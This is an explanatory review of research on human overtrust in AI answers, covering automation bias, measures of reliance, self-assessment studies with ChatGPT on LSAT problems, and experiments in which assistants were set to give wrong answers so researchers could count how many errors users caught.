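# Overtrust in AI Outputs and the Limits of Checking by Users

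## What is overtrust in AI, and what does checking an answer involve?

Overtrust in an AI system means believing it is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. Researchers studied the problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms decades before chatbots existed. The standard remedy then, much as it is now, was to have a person watch the machine and catch its mistakes. Chatbot providers therefore tell users to check the answers, but it is much less clear that users can do so.

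In one example of overtrust from 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). They did not know that a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind today's chatbots, had invented the cases.

The lawyers presumably believed the model could find precedents reliably, and that belief is overtrust. Filing the brief was overreliance, which means acting on an AI output that is wrong. If the model had found a real and useful precedent and the lawyers had rejected it because they dislike chatbots, that would have been underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong.

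What people believe about an AI's answer does not always match what they do with it. For example, a lawyer with a deadline in an hour may file a citation despite doubting it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), leaving about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A survey that finds people wary of AI is therefore weak evidence about whether they act on its answers.

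### The idea before chatbots

The classic statement of the problem comes from process control, such as running chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

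Human monitors could also lack the knowledge to check the computer, and Bainbridge wrote that they had been given "an impossible task." To see that a process has gone wrong, an operator must know what it should be doing, and skills decay when nobody uses them. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and more quickly, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

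Her point about attention applies only partly to chatbots, since users read one answer at a time and can usually stop to think. But people often ask a chatbot a question precisely because they do not know the answer, so her point about knowledge applies almost entirely.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms "misuse", for overreliance on automation, and "disuse", for its neglect. Meanwhile, psychologists working on aviation were studying automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, as the lawyers did, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to look for traps in a contract and overlook the one it left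 out.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with students on a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), half of the 80 volunteers flew with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found both kinds of error among professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, the pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to report feeling accountable. Some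 pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had never appeared, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on people's own reports of having checked.

Most later work builds on the account of trust that Lee and See gave in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

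Lee and See also asked how well people's trust matches what a machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Trust can also be too coarse, so that a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to how far people trust the machine. This matters for a chatbot, which may be excellent at summarising a court judgment and poor at citing one. A user who trusts it equally on both tasks will trust it too much or too little on at least one.

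Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" suggests a single cause, so organisations respond with training or new procedures. But quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Someone who never suspected an error needs different help from someone who suspected one but could not confirm it.

### The four steps of a check

It helps, then, to break a check into the steps that a user has to get through.

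The user must notice that a check is needed. This requires metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking, including judging what one does and does not know. Psychologists assess it partly by calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and actual accuracy. Lee and See use the same word for the match between trust and a machine's capability. A person who sees that they know too little can also decline to answer, which is called judgment suspension. LLMs make it harder to notice that a check is needed because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else.

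Then the user has to decide to make the effort to check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes people as weighing the benefit of careful thought against the effort it takes. They are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it might result in an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are rating the mood of a tweet. On this view, skipping a check can be sensible, and a later section works out when a check is worth the effort.

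A user who checks an answer must be able to tell whether it is correct. This ability, called evaluative capacity, varies by domain, so the same person may be able to judge answers about contract law but not about drug doses. It may also differ from the ability to produce the answer. For example, many people who could not write a sonnet can hear when a line doesn't scan.

Finally, the user has to act on the result, since knowing better doesn't help if they use the flawed answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from an LLM despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

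Looking up a citation is routine work for a lawyer, so the lawyers were able to check the invented citations. The check failed because either nobody saw the need for it or nobody took the trouble.

A user must complete all four steps to correct a wrong answer, so modest failure rates compound. If a user completes each step 80% of the time, given success at the one before, the chance of correcting a wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% rate is only an illustration; later sections show where each step fails and how often.

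### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. It cannot show overreliance, because it counts agreement with right and wrong answers alike. It also counts cases where the user would have given the same answer without the AI.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their minds. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. They computed two figures:

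- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

In the group that saw advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. People usually kept their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, but they also rejected most of the correct advice they got when their own answer was wrong. Their accuracy was 55.50% before they saw the advice and 53.94% after.

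The table below shows two imaginary users who each make 200 such decisions. User A's rates are close to those of that group, but the counts are invented. Each question has two possible answers, and both users keep any answer that the AI confirms.

| User's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | User A ends with the AI's answer | User B ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
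| Wrong | Right | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Agreement rate** | | 200 | 136 of 200 = 68% | 136 of 200 = 68% |
| **Relative AI reliance** | | 40 | 12 of 40 = 30% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | | 50 | 36 of 50 = 72% | 48 of 50 = 96% |
| **Overreliance rate** | | 100 | 64 of 100 = 64% | 52 of 100 = 52% |
| **Final accuracy** | | 200 | 108 of 200 = 54% | 132 of 200 = 66% |

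Both users agree with the AI 68% of the time, and each would have scored 55% alone. With the AI, User B scores 66% and User A scores 54%.

The overreliance rate in the table is the share of all wrong advice that the user ends up accepting. It looks alarming even for User B, but in 50 of the 52 cases where User B accepted wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They count only the cases where wrong advice led the user to abandon a right answer, which gives 28% for User A and 4% for User B. Researchers use both versions, so an overreliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases it includes. The wider version is still useful for measuring how many wrong answers get past the user, since for that purpose it hardly matters that the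 user would have made the same mistake unaided.

The two relative measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more ready to take good advice than people who saw explanations based on features, but less able to resist bad advice than people who saw no explanation. An overall score can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations did not make participants better at catching errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

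Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a deeper objection. The usual definition, they argue, mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they pick the occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the user's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's first answer)

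Overreliance then means a γ above that of an ideally rational person with the same information, and underreliance a γ below it.

In the table, user and AI disagree 90 times, and both users side with the AI in 26 of those cases, so γ is 29% for each. With one point per right answer, someone who always knew which side was right would follow the AI in 40 of the 90 disagreements (44%) and score 150. This is a ceiling, since nobody has the information to settle every case. By this standard both users rely on the AI too little, even though User A gave up 14 right answers to follow it. Someone who followed the AI only 26 times, but always when it was right, would score 136. Guo and colleagues call the 14-point gap between 150 and 136 reliance loss, and it is the same for both users. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions, and it is 28 points for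 User A and 4 for User B. The paper divides each loss by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone, which here is 150 − 110 = 40 points.

Whether people follow AI advice too often or follow it on the wrong questions changes what one would try to fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much with that problem.

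All these measures need a known right answer, so they can't be used for much of the personal advice that people now ask chatbots for. The relative measures and γ also need the user's own first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one, but people who type a question into a chatbot often haven't formed an answer. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, and they often had no stake in the tasks. The figures are better for comparing conditions within an experiment than for estimating how often people go wrong at work or at home.

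### Who starts the check

User-side verification covers any safeguard against wrong answers that depends on the user noticing a possible error and checking it. Examples include a link to a source and a line under the chat window advising people to verify important information.

A system-side safeguard starts automatically, whether or not the user doubts the answer. A drafting tool for lawyers could look up every citation in a case database and strike out those it cannot find. It could also use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI answer, for instance by having them write down their own view first. The user still makes the judgement in that case.

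Most such safeguards treat all users alike. A capability-conditioned intervention is a warning, delay, question or refusal whose use depends on an estimate of the user's evaluative capacity. For example, the drafting tool might withhold a list of citations from someone who has repeatedly accepted fake ones, but give it immediately to someone who catches them. The estimate can rest on declared capability (the user says they are a litigator), inferred capability (the system guesses from the user's vocabulary that they are one) or demonstrated capability (the user's score when judging answers already known to be right or wrong).

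## Can people tell when they know too little to judge an answer?

People have no reason to check an answer they don't doubt, so advice to check AI answers works only if users' doubts arise in roughly the right places, especially where they know too little to judge. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning gave a reason to expect that doubts won't arise there. They argued that the skill a person needs to do a task well is often the same skill they need to see that they did it badly. For example, a student with weak grammar will write bad sentences and notice nothing wrong when rereading them.

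Kruger and Dunning tested people on logical reasoning, grammar and humour, and asked how well they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high, according to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). High scorers slightly underestimated their standing. Training people in the task largely corrected the error, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) recount in *Knowing About Knowing*. This is consistent with the low scorers having lacked the knowledge to see their mistakes.

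If Kruger and Dunning are right, the people who most need to check a chatbot's answer are also the least likely to realize it. But their explanation is less well established than the pattern they found.

### The statistical objection

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), among others, have argued that the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile because most people think they are a bit better than average. People in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate by about 50 points, while people in the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate by about 26. The familiar pattern would appear even though the unskilled were no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

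Regression to the mean has a similar effect when people have some idea of their own ability. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who had a bad day. Someone who usually solves 10 problems out of 20, and predicts a score of 10, looks overconfident on a day they get 7 and modest on a day they get 13.

With enough data, researchers can allow for both effects. Jansen and colleagues (2021) gave 3,543 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American entrance exam for law schools, and asked how many they thought they had solved. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, fitted a model to these answers. In the model a person with skill θ solves each problem with probability Φ(θ), where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number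 into a probability (zero becomes 50%). The person's own view of that probability is

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The bias b is an optimism that the whole group shares. If σ is 1, people judge their skill correctly apart from that optimism. If σ is above 1, their estimates bunch towards the middle, so the least skilled overestimate their skill the most.

In Jansen's sample, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78 (95% interval 1.69 to 1.88). With these values, someone who can solve 5 of the 20 problems expects to have solved about 8, and someone who can solve 15 expects to have solved about 14.

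In this analysis, weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones, even after allowing for luck and general optimism. However, σ is a single number for the whole group. It shows that people's estimates follow their skill too loosely, but not that the unskilled have less insight than the skilled, which Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. The difference may not matter much to someone designing a safeguard, because the people with the most mistakes to find have the most inflated view of their work, whatever the cause.

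### Judging one's own work with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues then ran the same test with AI, in work later published in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In their first study, 246 people in the United States worked on the 20 LSAT problems with ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a 2024 model) open beside the questions, and had to consult it at least once per problem.

Participants who used ChatGPT averaged 12.98 right answers, compared with 9.45 for Jansen's participants, who had no help. But on average they thought they had got 16.50 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants did with its help, although 55% of them scored above 13.65.

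Much of this overestimate looks like overtrust in ChatGPT. Participants thought it would have solved about 18 of the problems by itself, over four more than it did. Their estimate of how many they could solve without AI hardly changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 afterwards.

They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person are paired at random, the right one has the higher rating 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants' confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which answers to double-check, and for 36 of the 246 it was no guide at all.

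ChatGPT users may have given themselves little information for judging its answers. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Often they pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

The second study gives little support for the claim in that news item's title that AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues recruited a new group with AI and a new group without it, 452 people in all, and promised both groups a bonus for estimating their score accurately. People with AI scored 13.31 on average and guessed they had scored 17.13. People without it scored 9.71 and guessed 13.62. Both groups overestimated by nearly four points, and their confidence was about equally poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the first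 study, the overestimate was about twice as large with AI as without, but that study compared its AI users with Jansen's participants, whom other researchers had recruited years earlier.

People do not always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a later test and on average guessed too low, by 0.93 points if they had worked without AI and by 0.53 if they had worked with it. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. AI use therefore does not make people overestimate themselves in every task. The firmer finding from the LSAT studies is that AI raised people's scores without making them better at judging those scores.

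AI did seem to change who was overconfident. In the first study, σ was 1.01 with AI, so the model could explain people's estimates without any bunching towards the middle. In the second, it was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without. On the first study's figures, someone who can solve 5 problems with AI expects to solve about 8, much as before. But someone who can solve 15 with AI expects about 17, compared with 14 for an unaided person at that level. The gap in overconfidence between weak and strong solvers narrowed because the strong began to overestimate themselves, while the weak judged themselves no better than before.

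This flattening is open to doubt. In the first study's raw scores, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7, and the pattern disappears only when that difference is modeled as the result of luck and shared optimism. The range of scores was also narrow, as expected when everyone uses the same assistant. Nearly half the participants scored exactly 14 or 15, so there was little difference in skill for their estimates to reflect.

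Knowing about AI did not help people judge their work. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. HIIT calls this a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is too strong for a correlation that accounts for about 4% of the variation. Participants assessed both their AI literacy and their scores themselves, and a person who exaggerates one may well exaggerate the other. Still, if technical knowledge protected people well against overestimating their AI-assisted work, the correlation should have been negative.

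### When "I don't know" is an option

The LSAT problems required an answer, but in ordinary life people can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether having an AI to ask changes how often people decline to answer.

If the AI were reliable, it would be sensible to rely on it, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would prove little. So the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. They asked about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details online, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

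In the first experiment, 314 people answered the six questions, and some of them could ask the AI each question. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave a blank. The researchers counted both as judgment suspension, along with random typing, but not hedged guesses such as "green?". People without access to the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and people with access did so on 6%.

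The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed them answers stored from the first run. This time suspension was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for people without AI and the second is for people with it. Wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and declined questions.

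| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | No | 17.3% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 10.0% | 55.1% → 88.6% |
| | Yes | 21.1% → 1.8% | 33.4% → 17.3% | 45.5% → 80.9% |
| Study 3, advice on request, reminders of the stakes | No | 31.7% → 1.7% | 27.8% → 10.5% | 40.5% → 87.8% |
| | Yes | 40.7% → 7.8% | 26.9% → 16.0% | 32.4% → 76.2% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | No | 34.5% → 1.2% | 27.1% → 7.2% | 38.4% → 91.6% |
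| | Yes | 39.3% → 7.1% | 27.1% → 14.3% | 33.6% → 78.6% |

With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right across the three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have written "I don't know", they would still have got 27.5% right. Their score was about two thirds lower, so they must also have used the AI in place of answers that they knew or would have guessed.

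Many participants probably copied the AI. The researchers had stored three AI answers for each question, 18 in all. At least one, that the turtle is green, was on their list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the researchers also accepted white with blue trim as the description of a football kit that was white and red. People who saw the advice automatically scored 7.2%.

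Meanwhile, people became much more confident. In Study 2, they rated their confidence after each question, and the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People who wrote "I don't know" also gave ratings, which must have lowered the average without the AI, but this explains very little of the gap, because the others would have averaged only about 36 even if all of those ratings had been zero. Shaw and Nave (2026), whose experiments the next section covers, also found that people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident.

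The chance to gain or lose money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.44 when it wasn't. In Study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three experiments, people with AI gave more right answers when money was at stake. Suspension did not rise measurably in Study 2, but it rose by about six percentage points among people with AI in Studies 3 and 4.

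Study 4 matters most for everyday use, because search engines and writing tools now often show AI answers without being asked. Suspension fell just as far when the advice appeared automatically. The stakes still raised right answers from 7.2% to 14.3% among people who saw the advice, and left them at 27.1% among people who did not. (One sentence in the paper reverses this.) The people shown the advice could not avoid seeing it, so the stakes must have led them to reject it more often.

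Marcoccia and colleagues expected monetary stakes to make people say "I don't know" more often, and the AI to weaken that effect. They found no sign that the AI weakened it in the three experiments. The stakes affected how often people said "I don't know" about as much with the AI as without it, but people with the AI said it far less often to begin with.

### Unwilling or unable?

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of the stakes that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". If ten cents is enough to make people reject some bad advice, some of them were already able to reject it. On this view, the remedy for overtrust is to give users a reason to care.

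This is right for some participants, but hard to believe for most. When money was at stake in Study 3, the rate of "I don't know" was still about 33 points lower with the AI than without it, and in Study 4 about 32 points lower. The stakes were small, but not compared with the basic fee of 30 pence. Under the payment rule in Study 3, people with AI would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

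The confidence ratings suggest why they still answered. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake in Study 2, average confidence among people with AI was 73.5. If that figure is roughly the chance they gave themselves of being right, most of them were trying to make money and expected to earn it by answering. Caring more would have helped them only if it led them to find out that the AI was wrong, and most had only a vague memory of the film to check it against, if they had seen it at all.

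Both explanations probably apply, to different people or on different questions. Some participants could have caught the error with a little more effort, and others felt no doubt. The experiments don't show how many belong in each group. The researchers did not test higher stakes or record whether the people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere.

It's also unclear how foolish the participants were. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. All three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. Someone used to chatbots like these would reasonably expect help with film trivia, and nothing in the experiment warned them that this AI was worse. In Studies 3 and 4, only about 43% of the answers people chose to give without AI were right. If you think the AI is right three quarters of the time,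 it makes sense to take its answer over a guess like that.

The experiments show that when the AI is bad, not knowing the answer themselves does little to make people cautious. People without AI could often tell that they didn't know the colour of the turtle, while those with AI had no independent knowledge of it either but no longer took this as a reason not to answer. The experiments don't show that AI access makes people worse off in general, because with a good model, fewer people writing "I don't know" could mean that more people found the answer.

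It isn't yet known whether the same happens outside film trivia. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the subject should matter, because they think the effect comes from having a fluent answer at hand. They may be right, but people deciding on a drug dose have more at stake than ten cents, and they probably know that a wrong dose is dangerous. The researchers also haven't tested an AI that is usually right. I expect "I don't know" to become rare with such an AI too, and its few errors to be just as hard to notice.

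### Why an answer feels like knowledge

People may fail to doubt an answer because they mistake fluency for knowledge. According to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) found strong overconfidence when learning material feels easy, and students may favour a fluent tutor for the same reason. Getting stuck on a sentence alerts readers that they have not understood it, but chatbot prose rarely gives them that signal. Steyvers and colleagues (discussed in a later section) found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

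Evidence that this happens in ordinary AI use is limited. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The claim that instant AI answers remove the friction that prompts reflection comes mostly from theoretical papers and narrative reviews. The film experiments don't settle the question either, because all the AI answers in them were fluent. Researchers would have to show people the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant prose and see whether more of them said "I don't know".

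People may also mistake having access to information for knowing it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), as described by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The usual explanation is that people who share a task with a knowledgeable partner lose track of which of them knows what. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the danger is greater with chatbots, since a search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one definite answer.

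This explanation fits the LSAT results less well. If participants had confused ChatGPT's knowledge with their own, they should have thought more highly of what they could do without it, but they did not. The film experiments asked people how confident they were in their answer, so a high rating may only mean that they trusted the AI. The difference matters because telling people how often the AI is wrong might help someone who trusts it too much, but would do less for someone who now thinks they understand the subject themselves.

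A third possibility is that users pick up the AI's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (Li et al., 2025), in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and telling people immediately whether they were right only partly reduced it. Of the three explanations, this one has the most direct experimental support. The effect could also help users if an AI expressed doubt where it was likely to be wrong. Step 3.5 Flash stated its stored answers about the films without hedging, so the jump in confidence there could have come from the AI's apparent confidence, from its fluency or from ordinary trust in chatbots.

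### Koch's hypothesis

Koch tries to fit these findings into a single account. It has become common to say that AI worsens the Dunning-Kruger effect, and he thinks this is too simple. Without tools, a person's work is a fair sign of their understanding: a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's essay. With AI, a novice can produce an essay that reads like an expert's. Koch proposes that people then judge themselves by the essay, so that three things happen together:

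- Output improves much more than understanding does.
- Self-assessment rises about as much as output.
- Calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

He expects the effect to be weaker in people who have some independent sign of how much they know, such as expertise, feedback from others or deliberate reflection. His paper synthesizes other people's work and its diagrams are schematic, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

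Some of the evidence fits Koch's account well. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people with AI scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and guessed their own scores to be 3.5 points higher, almost exactly as Koch's second condition predicts. As evidence of the gap between output and understanding, Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse when they then had to work without it.

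The film experiments fit Koch's account less well, because AI made people's answers worse and their confidence still rose. Koch could reply that people respond to how good an answer looks, and his paper does stress fluency. But then people's self-assessments would depend on how good the output looks, which has to be measured separately from how good it is.

Koch's account is also rather hard to refute, because he allows calibration either to decline or to stay the same, so only an improvement would count against him. He also expects people to rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. His account has to allow for both to be consistent with *Knowing About Knowing*, a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. People can therefore reject good advice because they are overconfident in themselves, as well as accept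 bad advice because they are overconfident in the AI.

Koch acknowledges that several of the studies he draws on cover only part of his account. A fair test would have the same people do a task with AI, rate their confidence in each answer, estimate their score, and then do a similar task alone. If he is right, people's estimates should follow their scores with AI, even among those who do badly without it.

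## How often do ordinary users check AI answers, and how many errors do they catch?

Researchers usually measure how many AI errors people catch by planting some and counting how many get through. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

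Participants could use or ignore an assistant built on GPT-4o, in a chat window next to each puzzle. If they asked it about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first study, 238 people could use an AI assistant and 121 could not. Those with the assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

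Both figures leave out questions on which people never opened the chat. With those included, people accepted a wrong answer from the assistant on about 42% of the questions for which its answer was wrong, whether or not they saw it. In the preprint's pooled data from all three studies, when people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong one 7.1% of the time. The 73.2% is lower than the first two figures mainly because it includes people who earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

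Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgement with hardly any scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle and still reached the AI's wrong answer of 10 cents would count as having surrendered. This probably happened often, since people without the assistant got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

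Comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of how much the assistant reduced accuracy. When it was set to be wrong, people who had it got 31.5% of questions right, 14.3 points less than people without it. If the assistant made no difference when people left the chat closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of these questions on which they opened it, which is a loss of about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on those questions. So although people accepted about four in five of the planted errors they saw, they lost a right answer because of the assistant only about one time in four. In the other cases where they accepted the error, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

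The confidence ratings suggest that many participants missed errors because they never doubted the assistant. Average confidence was 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it, and it was not measurably lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant. Those who rejected a wrong answer but gave another wrong one had some doubt but could not solve the puzzle.

### Time pressure, money and trust

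In the second study, 485 people had the assistant on all but one question, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit cut accuracy on the question without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But in the pooled analysis, the share of wrong answers that people both rejected and corrected fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6.2%. Shaw and Nave see this as more surrender, but people in a hurry may have lacked the time to work out the right answer, which is a failure of ability.

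The third study, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people catch wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just more suspicious.

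Without the assistant, the same group scored 64.2% and the control group 42.4%. Evidently, many people could solve the puzzles but had not been making the effort. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which mattered. The money gave people a reason to make an effort, while the feedback could also have made them doubt the assistant. Ordinary chatbot users seldom get either, and even with both, participants accepted more than half of the planted errors they saw.

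People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. In the first study, the odds of following wrong advice were 3.5 times as high for people whose trust was one standard deviation above average. The odds were 0.23 times as high for people who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Someone who would otherwise accept 80% of wrong answers would accept about 93% with the higher trust and about 48% with the higher test score.

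The result for trust is more consistent than the result for fluid intelligence, which made no clear difference to whether participants followed advice in the second study. But participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the assistant. If trust does cause people to accept errors, it probably does so by keeping them from doubting the assistant, whereas fluid intelligence helps them work out the answer themselves.

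### Who checks, and what they find

Shaw and Nave did not record whether anyone checked an answer, and most researchers in this field don't either. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies. By their count, all 18 looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism.

Blanchard and colleagues were mainly interested in AI advisors that carry an organisation's name, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. People might check these less because they assume the organisation has vetted the answers. This is still a guess, because Blanchard and colleagues found hardly any direct studies of such advisors.

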